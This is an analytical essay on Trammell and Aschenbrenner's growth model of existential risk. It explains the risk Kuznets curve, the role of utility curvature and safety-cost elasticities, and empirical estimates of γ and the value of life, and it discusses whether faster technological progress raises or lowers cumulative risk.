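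In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard today is about 0.108 percent a year, and the future is worth about 210 years of present consumption. With β = 2, if people gave up 1 percent of their consumption for a year, the hazard for that year would fall by 2 percent, to a little under 0.106 percent. That reduction is worth about 0.45 percent of a year's consumption. A dollar spent on safety therefore buys about 45 cents of benefit, so the planner doesn't spend it.

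A higher hazard also lowers v. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the threat of extinction works like extra impatience and so weakens the incentive to prevent it, a point Polasky and colleagues made about a fishery. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition, this effect is usually outweighed because the planner multiplies v by the hazard. If welfare and the hazard never changed, v would equal u/(ρ + δ). At a discount rate of 2 percent, raising the hazard from 0.1 to 1 percent a year would lower v by 30 percent but make any given percentage cut in the hazard seven times as valuable. The paradox holds for a measure that removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, or for one whose benefits come only after many dangerous decades.

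### Why the planner waits, and what she does afterwards

With no safety spending, x is 1 and consumption equals A. Spending nothing is then best as long as

A^(−(α+γ−1)) ≥ δ̄ × β × v

As technology advances, the left side falls. The right side rises, because a society that starts with better technology can have the same safety and more consumption at every later date, which makes its future more valuable. The two sides are therefore equal at only one date, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call t*.

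The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard starts at about 0.024 percent a year, and people are so poor that a year of life is worth only 0.83 times their annual consumption. By the present day, year 75, the hazard is four and a half times as high and a year of life is worth four times annual consumption. Both keep rising until about year 100, when the first dollar spent on safety finally produces a dollar of benefit.

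After t*, the best x is

x = (δ̄ × β × A^(α+γ−1) × v)^(−1/(β+γ−1))

More technology and a more valuable future both lower x. But when γ is above 1, each year's welfare has a ceiling, so v cannot rise above 1/(ρ(γ − 1)), which is 100 in the simulation. Today v is already about 70. In the long run v barely changes, and only the growth of technology keeps pushing x down.

| Quantity | Long-run growth rate | In the simulation |
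| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction consumed, x | −g(α + γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) | −1.2% a year |
| Consumption, C | g(β − α)/(β + γ − 1) | +0.8% a year |
| Hazard rate, δ | −g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) | −0.4% a year |

The last row combines two large effects that nearly cancel. Technology growing at 2 percent a year raises the hazard by 2 percent. The fall in x lowers it by twice 1.2 percent, or 2.4 percent, so the hazard declines by a net 0.4 percent a year.

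Before t*, the hazard grows at the rate αg, also 2 percent a year here. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the hazard's rise and later fall an existential risk Kuznets curve. The economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops, and environmental economists later proposed the same pattern for pollution. Aschenbrenner draws the comparison with pollution in *securing posterity*, a Works in Progress essay on an earlier version of the model. The hazard function also closely resembles the damage function in Nancy Stokey's 1998 model of pollution.

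The curve offers an economic explanation for a time of perils, in which a society can become able to destroy itself before it is rich enough to want to spend much on preventing this.

In their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the Kuznets curve as one of two indirect ways technology can lower risk. The other is that technology may provide solutions to existing dangers. The restriction α > 0 in the 2024 model allows such solutions, but only if new dangers outweigh them when the safety share stays the same.

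### Why survival requires γ above 1

A falling hazard isn't enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting, since cumulative risk can still grow without limit. Rearranging the first-order condition shows how fast the hazard falls:

δ = C^(1−γ)/(β × v)

Consumption grows exponentially in the long run for any γ, so the answer depends on how the numerator changes relative to v.

If γ is above 1, the numerator shrinks as people get richer, while v settles near its ceiling. With γ = 1.5, the hazard is eventually inversely proportional to the square root of consumption, so it halves each time consumption quadruples. Since consumption grows exponentially, the hazard declines exponentially. Cumulative risk therefore stays finite, and the chance of surviving forever is positive.

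If γ equals 1, the numerator is always 1. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so welfare and v both grow linearly over time, and the hazard falls roughly as 1/t. The hazard multiplied by the elapsed time approaches ρ/((β − α)g), which is 1 with the simulation's other numbers. The hazard would be about 0.1 percent a year after a thousand years, but catastrophe is still certain eventually if the hazard falls only as fast as 1/t.

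If γ is below 1, welfare has no ceiling and v grows as fast as C^(1−γ). The hazard then approaches a constant. With γ = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the constant is 0.5 percent a year, roughly five times today's hazard. At that rate, civilisation would last another 200 years on average. The planner still raises the safety share, letting x fall by 1 percent a year while consumption grows by 1 percent, but this only keeps the hazard from rising. To reduce it further, she would have to give up consumption that she still values highly.

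When γ is above 1, wealthy people have few better uses for their money than protecting themselves. This spending creates a positive chance of surviving forever, though the planner never aims for that.

Her impatience affects the size of that chance but not whether it exists. If the discount rate were 1 percent instead of 2, the value of the future would eventually be twice as high. The hazard at each distant date would be about 43 percent lower, but it would still decline by 0.4 percent a year.

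If γ is only just above 1, the chance of surviving for ever is positive but can be low, because the hazard declines very slowly in the long run. With γ = 1.1, it falls by less than 0.1 percent a year and takes more than seven centuries to halve. Solving the model with that value and everything else unchanged gives civilisation about a 21 percent chance of surviving for ever from today, compared with about 84 percent when γ = 2. A study that established only that γ was above 1 would therefore leave the chance of survival almost completely uncertain.

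### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, a 2 percent growth rate and a 2 percent discount rate as central estimates from macroeconomics. They set A at 2 in year 0. With α = 1, β = 2 and δ̄ = 0.00012, the hazard is about 0.1 percent today and peaks near year 100, 25 years from now. They chose the elasticities partly to make a clear picture, so this peak is an assumption rather than a forecast.

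Solving their equations with these numbers gives the path below. Possible consumption is the technology level, A, as a multiple of its level today.

| Years from today | Possible consumption | Safety share | Actual consumption (today = 1) | Hazard per year | Chance of having survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11% | 100% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.18% | 97% |
| 75 | 4.5 | 46% | 2.4 | 0.14% | 89% |
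| 125 | 12 | 71% | 3.5 | 0.11% | 84% |
| 225 | 90 | 92% | 7.6 | 0.07% | 77% |
| 325 | 665 | 97.5% | 17 | 0.045% | 73% |

The chance of surviving for ever, starting from today, is about 65 percent.

The hazard rises much faster than it falls. A century after the peak, when society is giving up 71 percent of possible consumption, the hazard has only returned to today's level. In the long run, it halves about every 170 years.

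Most of the danger therefore comes after the peak. A 65 percent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43. Between today and the peak, the hazard grows at 2 percent a year, from 0.108 to 0.178 percent, which adds up to (0.00178 − 0.00108)/0.02 = 0.035, or about 8 percent of the total. The other 92 percent comes after the planner has started spending on safety, and half of the total comes more than 160 years from now.

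In this simulation, the time of perils lasts for centuries, and the generation that sees the hazard begin to fall still faces almost all of the risk. If that generation relaxed its precautions, it would lose most of the benefit.

Without precautions, x would stay at 1 and the hazard would keep growing at 2 percent a year. The chance of surviving the next 225 years would then be below 1 percent, compared with 77 percent on the planner's path. In this model, growth makes a planner willing to spend enormous amounts on safety but doesn't produce safety by itself, so the business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), is wrong to sum up the paper with the phrase "growth builds its own seatbelts". Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument doesn't support people who oppose regulating dangerous technology, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing about severe regulation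 sooner.

Real governments may not behave like the planner when they get rich. In a 2019 forum discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however much they consume. The derivation still holds, because its single planner has no rivals, but the objection limits what can be inferred from the curve about the world's future.

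### Zero safety spending at first

On the optimal path, the hazard rises only while the planner spends nothing on safety, and it begins to fall as soon as she spends anything. Stokey's model of pollution has the same sharp turn from rising to falling. This pattern doesn't match the past century, in which people have begun to spend money on preventing catastrophes while the danger has probably grown.

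The cause is the shape of the hazard function when safety spending is near zero. With β = 2, giving up the first 1 percent of consumption removes only about 2 percent of the hazard. If the hazard is low, even that isn't worth doing. In reality, the first measures a society takes, such as putting locks on missile silos or setting up a phone line between hostile governments, probably reduce the hazard most for their cost, and some of them are very cheap.

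Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore try a second function, which multiplies the original hazard by

(1 − (1 − x)^ε)/x

where ε lies between one half and 1. They use ε = 0.6. The first sliver of safety spending now lowers the hazard at an infinite rate per dollar, though the rate drops quickly. Giving up 0.1 percent of consumption removes about 1.7 percent of the hazard, instead of 0.2 percent. Giving up 1 percent removes about 7 percent.

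With this change, some spending is worthwhile as soon as the future has any positive value. The planner gives up roughly 1 percent of consumption today and more each year, but for several decades her spending doesn't grow fast enough to stop the hazard from rising. The hazard's path is now a smooth hump instead of a sharp turn. The added factor lowers the hazard at any given x, but it settles at 0.6 when x is close to zero, so it doesn't affect the long-run growth rates and survival still requires γ above 1.

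The repair is mathematically convincing, but it shows that when a planner should start spending depends almost entirely on how effective the first few safety measures are. The original function puts the start date 25 years from now and the amended one puts it in the past, although both give nearly the same hazard today. The model therefore doesn't justify claiming that it is too early to spend anything on safety.

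### A safety share that approaches one

The other odd feature is that the safety share approaches 100 percent in the long run, because the fraction consumed halves about every 58 years. It is hard to picture a society giving up 97.5 percent of what it could consume.

A safety share of 97.5 percent seems strange partly because it is measured against a level of consumption that nobody has experienced. By the time the share is that high, possible consumption is 665 times today's, and people consume 17 times as much as they do now. Nearly everyone wouldn't have to work on safety, because most of the 97.5 percent could be goods that people know how to make but have decided are too dangerous to produce.

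The exact speed depends on the hazard function, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner check it with a function based on redundant safeguards. Each unit of consumption carries a small risk of causing a catastrophe. Society can attach safeguards to it, and a catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails. If each one fails half the time, independently of the others, ten of them cut the danger about a thousandfold. The hazard becomes

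δ = δ̄ × A × x × e^(−b(1−x)/x)

where (1 − x)/x is the number of safeguards per unit of consumption, and b is larger the more reliable each safeguard is.

Safety is much cheaper here because each added layer cuts the danger by the same proportion. The planner therefore reduces the hazard faster, at g(γ − 1) a year, which is 1 percent with the simulation's numbers instead of 0.4 percent. She also gives up consumption more slowly, so x eventually falls like 1/t. If each safeguard fails half the time, she needs about one more layer every 23 years. The safety share still approaches 100 percent, but consumption eventually grows almost as fast as technology.

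The weak point of this argument is its assumption that safeguards fail independently. A dangerous technology that defeats one safeguard may well defeat the rest. When failures are linked, each new safeguard removes less of the danger, and society is closer to the harsher case described by the first function.

The safety share approaches one in both of these examples, but it may not always do so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that it does for a wide range of hazard functions, provided that technology doesn't lower the hazard too quickly by itself. With γ = 1.5, the result is guaranteed if a 1 percent advance in technology, at an unchanged safety share, always lowers the hazard by clearly less than half a percent. If new technology were more protective than that, a society might become safe without giving up nearly everything it could consume. The technological solutions in the 2025 version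 could matter most in this case.

### What happens with other hazard functions

The rise and fall of the hazard doesn't depend on the particular formula either. For γ above 1, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the best hazard rate must approach zero whenever consumption grows without limit. If a substantial hazard remained, people would gain by spending a little more to reduce it, because giving up that consumption lowers their welfare less and less as they get richer.

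The result depends on consumption continuing to grow, which it doesn't for some hazard functions. Suppose α and β both equal 1, so that the hazard is proportional to A × x, which is consumption. Better technology doesn't let the planner make the same consumption safer. She eventually stops consumption from growing, because every increase would raise the hazard proportionally. The hazard never approaches zero, and catastrophe is certain however rich the society could have been.

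Consumption also has to grow fast enough. In the main model, the hazard is eventually proportional to C^(1−γ), so it falls faster than 1/t only if consumption grows faster than t^(1/(γ−1)). With γ = 1.5, consumption must grow faster than t², and with γ = 1.1, faster than t^10. Even slow exponential growth eventually meets both requirements, because it overtakes any power of t. The requirement is harder to meet if growth slows over time, and much harder if γ is also close to 1.

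## Whether richer societies would pay more for safety

The planner's growing sacrifices for safety give civilisation a chance of lasting only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they focus on such values partly because these produce the important results and partly to match the evidence. Economists can't observe γ directly, so they infer it from people's choices about saving, work and danger, but different kinds of choices imply different values.

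### Evidence from saving and work

A high expected return on savings gives people a reason to consume less now and more later. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures how strongly they respond. If the expected real interest rate rises by one percentage point and people plan for their consumption to grow half a percentage point faster, the elasticity is 0.5. With the planner's utility function, this elasticity equals 1/γ. A high γ means that people prefer steady consumption, so they postpone little of it even when the return is high.

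Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, found that US consumption growth barely changed after the Second World War, even as expected returns on shares, Treasury bills and savings accounts rose and fell. He concluded that the elasticity of intertemporal substitution was unlikely to be much above 0.1 and might be zero, which at face value puts γ at about 10 or more. But Hall warned against reading this as a measure of risk aversion, because people that averse to risk would never take the chances that real people take.

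Later estimates are less extreme. *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption Revisited* covers twenty rich countries and rejects an elasticity of zero. Havránek examined 2,735 estimates from 169 studies and found that researchers too often discard negative and insignificant results, which inflates the average by about 0.5. After correcting for this, he found an elasticity of zero in studies of whole economies and 0.3 to 0.4 in studies of people who own financial assets. The second range implies a γ of 2.5 to 3.3. He considers elasticities above 0.8 inconsistent with most of the evidence, so γ should be at least 1.25.

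The data may still be misleading, because whatever moves interest rates may also change how much people want to save. *A Tax-Based Estimate of the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* therefore compares people who earn different after-tax returns at the same time because their tax rates differ. It estimates the elasticity at about 2, which would put γ at only 0.5.

There is also some evidence that γ isn't constant. Havránek, Horvath, Irsova and colleagues found that households in rich countries respond more strongly to returns, as do rich households within a country. This could mean that γ is lower for richer people, or only that they find it easier to save and borrow. If γ falls with wealth, today's estimates are too high for the distant future, when the planner's consumption is many times ours.

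Working hours provide another test of how high γ is. When wages rise by 1 percent, each hour of work pays 1 percent more, which encourages people to work longer. But people are also richer, so each dollar they earn is worth about γ percent less to them. If γ is above 1, the second effect is stronger and people work less. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, points out that higher wages don't cause sharp cuts in working hours, so γ can't be very high.

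Chetty estimated γ from 33 sets of estimates of how people's work responds to wages and other income. The average was 0.71, and the range was 0.15 to 1.78. These figures may be slightly too low if people value consumption more when they are working. But workers who lose their jobs reduce consumption by less than 10 percent, which limits this effect. Allowing for it raises the average only to 0.97. γ would exceed 2 only if wage rises reduced work more sharply than any of the studies found.

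Putting these values into Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, with everything else unchanged, gives very different futures.

| Evidence | Implied γ | Hazard in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A Tax-Based Estimate* | 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year |
| Chetty, average | 0.71 | Settles at 0.29% a year |
| Chetty, average after the adjustment | 0.97 | Settles at 0.03% a year |
| Chetty, highest | 1.78 | Falls by 0.6% a year |
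| Havránek, asset owners | 2.5 to 3.3 | Falls by 0.9 to 1.1% a year |
| Hall, at face value | 10 | Falls by 1.6% a year |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Chetty among their evidence for values above 1, but his main result is an upper bound of 2, and his average estimates are slightly below 1. At a value of 0.71, the hazard would eventually become constant, leaving civilisation about 345 more years on average.

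### How the value of life changes with income

None of this evidence involves a choice between consumption and survival. People make such choices when they accept higher pay for a dangerous job, and economists use them to estimate the value of a statistical life. The income elasticity of that value is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent.

This elasticity is closely related to γ. Let L be the value of a year of life, u(C)/u′(C), as a multiple of what the person consumes in a year. If consumption rises by 1 percent, u(C) rises by 1/L percent and u′(C) falls by γ percent, so

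income elasticity = γ + 1/L

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses an L of 4 today and a γ of 1.5, which gives an elasticity of 1.75. With the same L, an elasticity of 1 would imply a γ of only 0.75, and a γ of 1 would require an elasticity of 1.25 today.

As people get richer, the elasticity approaches γ if γ is above 1, because L grows without limit and 1/L shrinks toward zero. If γ is 1 or lower, the elasticity in the model approaches 1. Lasting survival therefore requires the value of life to grow faster than income by some fixed margin, however rich people become.

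Once the planner has begun to spend, the optimal hazard is 1/(βv), where v is the value of the future measured in years of current consumption. If the value of life rises in proportion to income (an elasticity of 1), v stays constant and so does the hazard. If a society becomes four times as rich, its optimal hazard halves with an elasticity of 1.5 and nearly doubles with an elasticity of 0.55.

The best-known estimates are close to this last figure. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The value of a statistical life*, reviewed more than 60 studies of what workers in ten countries are paid for facing deadly risks, and put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.6. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, which uses surveys of what people would pay for safety, finds about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values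 of a Statistical Life*, point out that many nations lack accurate values, so such comparisons rest on uneven data.

With L at 4, an elasticity of 0.55 implies that γ is about 0.3, which is far below 1 and hardly compatible with the evidence from saving. Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk*, calls the conflict an anomaly. A high γ requires an income elasticity at least as high, but the measured elasticity is so low that it is hard to reconcile even with a γ below 1. Evans and Smith explain some of the discrepancy with a more detailed model of the household. For example, a family hit by a medical bill may work more, and a mortgage limits how it can adjust. Both factors affect γ and the income elasticity.

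Estimates based on changes over time are higher. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980*, compared US workers across four decades and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7, close to the simulation's 1.75. Such estimates are more relevant to the planner, who wants to know how a whole society's choices change as it grows richer. A comparison of rich and poor workers in the same year may reflect other differences between them. But the study covers only one country, and over those four decades its workers also became better educated and learned more about the dangers of their jobs.

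γ could plausibly be above or below 1. Estimates from studies of saving are mostly above 1, those from studies of work are on average slightly below 1, and those from studies of dangerous jobs conflict. A γ of 1.5 is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't justify treating a positive chance of lasting survival as an established result.

### Health spending and pollution

Another way to test the theory is to look at what societies have done as they got richer. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) used this theory to explain why health rose from about 5 percent of US spending in 1950 to about 15 percent in 2000. In their model, a third car or a bigger television adds little to a year that is already comfortable, while an extra year of life is worth as much as ever, so as people get richer they spend a growing share of their income on living longer.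 Hall and Jones projected that the optimal health share for the United States would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century.

The rise in health spending fits the theory, but rising income may not have caused it. Doctors can now treat diseases that were untreatable in 1950, and insurance hides the price of treatment from patients. In *Income and Health Spending*, Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2013) estimated the effect of income using changes in oil prices, which raised incomes more in parts of the United States with large oil reserves. They found that a 1 percent rise in income increased health spending by only about 0.7 percent, so rising income alone would have reduced the share of income spent on health.

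Pollution is a closer parallel because governments have to limit it. In Nancy Stokey's 1998 paper *Are There Limits to Growth?*, a poor society uses the most productive and dirtiest methods available, so its pollution rises with output. Once it is rich enough, it switches to progressively cleaner methods that produce less. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, damage rises and then falls as the economy develops, provided γ is high enough. The threshold in Stokey's model is also 1. But pollution only has to fall for her society to be better off, whereas the hazard has to fall fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite over all time.

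Economists call the rise and fall of pollution as income grows an environmental Kuznets curve. In the 1990s, Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared pollution across countries and found that most kinds began to decline before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002), in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, checked the result for three air pollutants with more data and found little support for it, because the shape of the curve depended heavily on which countries, cities and years they included and which other factors they controlled for.

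Incomes rise and technology gets cleaner over time, so it is hard to tell which of them reduced pollution. A rich country can also clean its own air by importing goods from places with dirty factories, even if global pollution doesn't fall, whereas humanity can't protect itself from extinction by moving the danger elsewhere.

Even where pollution clearly fell, rising wealth may not have been the main cause. In Stokey's model, society gives up a growing share of its possible output to become cleaner. But *Economic Growth and the Environment*, Brock and Taylor's 2005 review, reports that US emissions of several pollutants fell for decades while the cost of controlling them stayed at around 2 percent of output or less. This suggests that pollution control got cheaper and better, while people's willingness to sacrifice for it changed less. If the same is true of existential risk, it might fall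 without the enormous share of resources that the planner eventually devotes to safety. But that would depend on inventors finding protective technology in time, which greater wealth alone doesn't guarantee.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes a more favourable view and says that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. The data are also consistent with explanations based on better medicine and cheaper filters.

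### How much consumption safety costs

The planner's choice also depends on β, which determines how much danger she can remove for a given sacrifice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use β = 2 in their simulation, but in an appendix they estimate β from the $400 billion package of safety measures that Shulman and Thornley proposed for the next decade.

1. Shulman and Thornley expect the package to reduce a risk of 1.85 percent by at least 0.1 percentage points. The remaining risk is at most 1 − 0.1/1.85 = 0.946 of the original.
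2. The world consumes about $72.5 trillion a year. If that grows by 2 percent a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, the next ten years of consumption are worth about $626 trillion today.
3. The package costs 0.064 percent of this, so the fraction consumed, x, falls from 1 to 0.99936.
4. The hazard is proportional to x^β. Solving 0.99936^β = 0.946 gives β = ln(0.946)/ln(0.99936), or about 87.

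Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this estimate only to support their assumption that safety spending has diminishing returns, which requires β to be above 1. They say the estimate would show this for at least some levels of spending even if it were wrong by three orders of magnitude, but that overstates the margin. The package removes 5.4 percent of the risk for 0.064 percent of consumption, a ratio of about 85, so a larger error would bring β below 1.

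Replacing 2 with 87 changes the simulation's long-run results a great deal.

| Change per year in the long run | β = 2 | β = 87 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction consumed, x | −1.2% | −0.03% |
| Consumption, C | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| Hazard rate, δ | −0.4% | −1.0% |

With β at 87, the hazard halves about every 70 years instead of every 170. The fraction consumed takes about two thousand years to halve, so people become safer with almost no loss in their standard of living. The planner also starts spending on safety much earlier. She would already be doing so in 1949, when the simulation begins, and today she would give up about 3.5 percent of consumption to remove about 95 percent of the hazard.

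Even a low γ is less worrying when safety is cheap. With γ at Chetty's average of 0.71, catastrophe is still certain to happen eventually, but the hazard settles at about 0.005 percent a year, and civilisation lasts about 21,000 years on average instead of 345.

These results are too favorable to trust, since Shulman and Thornley's figures cover only the first 0.064 percent of consumption given up for safety. That spending includes the cheapest and most obvious measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. Giving up 3.5 percent would mean spending more than fifty times as much, and the estimate doesn't show that the additional measures would work as well. The long-run growth rates require even more extrapolation, because they depend on the effect of safety spending in a society that already gives up almost everything it could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the calculation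 can't show whether β stays constant.

The starting figures are also uncertain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat Shulman and Thornley's 1.85 percent as the chance of an existential catastrophe, though it includes disasters that would leave survivors and may be easier to prevent. The estimate of β also depends on who pays, and measuring the cost of the same package against ten years of US GDP instead of world consumption gives a β of about 42. Jones's baseline assumptions about AI imply a much lower β of about 3.5, because in his model the first 1 percent of income spent on safety removes about 3.5 percent of the risk.

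All these figures are consistent with a β that is high for the first few measures and low for later ones. In that case, the planner would have good reason to spend something now, but her successors might still face the slow and costly decline in the original simulation.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questions whether there is good reason to expect any decline in existential risk. He starts from a puzzle about the belief that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important because the risk is high. If the risk is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth one unit, the expected value of the future is (1 − r)/r, which is 4 when r is 20 percent. Removing this century's risk completely raises that value to 1/r, or 5. The gain is one unit whatever r is, because a higher risk makes this century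 more dangerous but also leaves less of a future to save.

Preventing an existential catastrophe this century is worth far more if the danger is temporary. If the risk were 20 percent this century and close to zero afterwards, surviving this century would secure a very long future. The astronomical importance of reducing risk therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level. This is why it matters to Thorstad that the hypothesis lacks a strong defence.

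Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary*, a forum digest of his later article *High Risk, Low Reward*. But he objects that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model, danger comes from consumption, while the most worrying dangers plausibly come from advancing technology. A society that consumed less wouldn't necessarily be protected from an engineered virus. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* instead attributes the model's optimism to its assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly, but hadn't checked this.

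Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad's criticism applies to the earlier draft and that their current model is robust to it. In that model, the hazard rises directly with technology, and the planner can reduce it by banning dangerous production methods as well as by spending on protection.

This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but the model still depends on β being larger than α, so that society can always make itself safer without becoming poorer. Thorstad can therefore accept the new model and still ask why anyone should believe that β is larger than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's only evidence about the size of β is the calculation that gave 87, which covers a few inexpensive measures against today's dangers.

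### From familiar harms to an unprecedented one

People learned about smog and dangerous factories by living with them. They could count the deaths, try a remedy and see whether the number fell. If a government acted too late, many people suffered, but the survivors could demand stricter rules. Much of the decline in ordinary harms came from action taken after the damage.

Nobody can learn the risk of extinction this way. If the hazard has been 0.01 percent a year since 1949, the chance of surviving until now was about 99 percent, and if it has been 0.1 percent, the chance was about 93 percent. Survival is therefore almost no evidence for one rate over the other, although the planner would react very differently to the two. Near misses and smaller disasters provide some information, but people have to judge how close each one came, and they may disagree.

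Studies of dangerous jobs have a similar limitation. A worker who takes extra pay for a small annual risk of death faces a danger that has killed others in the same trade. If he has a rough idea of the size of the risk, his choice shows how much pay he requires to accept it. A voter deciding whether to support restrictions on a new technology has no comparable experience. She might value her life as highly as the theory predicts and still oppose the restrictions because she doesn't believe in the danger.

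The Kuznets curve may then appear late or not at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the curve depends on humanity realising that the risk is growing, and that a lack of coordination could prevent the response. It also considers transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to reshape the whole economy. If the values of these systems become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption adds to existential risk, society may underestimate the danger and never take the precautions. A richer society would be willing to pay for safety in this case, but too late to make a difference.

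The safety share seems to have risen over the past 300 years, as the theory predicts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the historian Thomas Moynihan, who argues that 300 years ago the idea of humans causing their own extinction essentially didn't exist, so apparently nobody spent anything to prevent it. But people then also had no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of greater wealth from the effect of greater danger.

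## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology down is usually not the safer choice, even when the hazard will rise for decades before it falls. In their model, a society that moves through the dangerous levels of technology faster is more likely to survive in the long run, though the next few decades may become riskier. The argument is strong when the danger comes from having a technology, but much weaker when it comes from developing one.

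### Counting risk by technology level

Instead of adding up the hazard over time to get cumulative risk, X, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up over technology levels. Suppose the hazard depends only on the technology level, A, and technology always advances. Let Ȧ be the speed of progress, meaning the amount by which A rises in a year. Society then takes dA/Ȧ years to cross a small step dA, so

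X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA

The first integral runs over all future dates and the second over all technology levels above today's. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, an advance of 1 percent takes about six months. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, this adds 0.05 percentage points to cumulative risk. If technology grows by 4 percent a year, the same advance takes three months and adds half as much risk.

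An acceleration is faster movement along a given sequence of technology levels. It shortens the time society spends at some levels without changing how dangerous any of them is, so it can't raise cumulative risk, even if every new level is more dangerous than the last. In that case the hazard rises faster, but society spends less time at each level.

A temporary acceleration lowers cumulative risk only if that risk was finite to begin with. If it was infinite, subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite, and catastrophe remains certain. A permanent acceleration may make an infinite total finite.

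A permanent halt to technological progress fixes the hazard at its current level, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

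### Temporary rises in technology

A temporary rise in the technology level differs from an acceleration because it doesn't shorten the time society spends at any other level. Suppose society gains access to better technology for a year, loses it, and then continues along its original path. Cumulative risk rises if the advanced level is more dangerous and falls if it is safer.

When a planner sets policy, the effect of faster progress on risk depends on whether she has begun to spend on safety. With the numbers from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, raising technology by 10 percent for a year raises that year's hazard by 10 percent if she is still spending nothing. If she has begun to spend, the hazard falls by about 2 percent, because she spends some of the extra wealth on safety.

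A permanent increase in the level of technology usually amounts to an acceleration. When technology grows by 2 percent a year, a permanent 10 percent increase is equivalent to jumping ahead by about five years. But if technology is about to stagnate for a century, the same increase keeps society at a more dangerous level of technology for that century and spares it only a few years of risk afterwards.

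### How expected growth affects policy today

When policy is endogenous, acceleration can lower risk in a second way. Faster future growth makes the future more valuable, so the planner will sacrifice more now to protect it. At each technology level where she spends on safety, she therefore chooses a higher safety share than she would if she expected slower growth.

This effect is limited when γ is above 1 because the value of the future then has a ceiling. In the simulation, the first dollar spent on safety today buys about 45 cents of benefit, and it would buy only about 64 cents even if the value of the future were at its ceiling. So the planner would spend nothing today, however fast she expected technology to grow. Once she starts spending, a 10 percent increase in the value of the future lowers the hazard by about 7 percent at a given technology level.

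People who worry about the distant future often try to persuade others to discount it less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare how this and making society richer affect risk. In the distant future of their simulation, a permanent 10 percent increase in technology lowers the hazard by about 2 percent, while dividing the discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7 percent. The two would be equally effective if γ were 3 instead of 1.5.

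### A ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use their simulation to calculate what would happen if technology jumped ahead by ten years today. At 2 percent growth, the jump multiplies the technology level, A, by e^0.2, or about 1.22. Because the planner's policy depends only on the current technology level and what comes after it, society would skip ten years of the hazard's path.

1. The hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and would have grown by 2 percent a year, so the skipped years would have added 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011, to cumulative risk.
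2. Removing that risk multiplies the chance of surviving for ever by e^0.011, or about 1.011.
3. That chance was about 65 percent, so it rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

The gain is small because the leap skips ten fairly safe years. A ten-year leap at the hazard's peak would remove about one and a half times as much risk.

The leap also makes the near future more dangerous. The hazard jumps by 22 percent at once and reaches its peak ten years earlier. In the simulation, the chance of a catastrophe within the next 25 years rises from about 3.4 to 3.9 percent. For roughly a century, society is slightly less likely to have survived to any given date than without the leap. After that, the risk avoided by skipping years makes up for the earlier peak.

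Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest in their slides that this short-term rise can create an illusion that growth is risky, and add that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual argument for slowing progress, which is to protect distant generations. Someone who cares only about her children and grandchildren therefore has a reason to oppose the leap, unless its other benefits are large enough.

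### Risk from development itself

So far the hazard has depended on the technology society already has. If the danger comes from developing new technology, moving faster packs the same dangerous steps into less time. To study this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner change the hazard to

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

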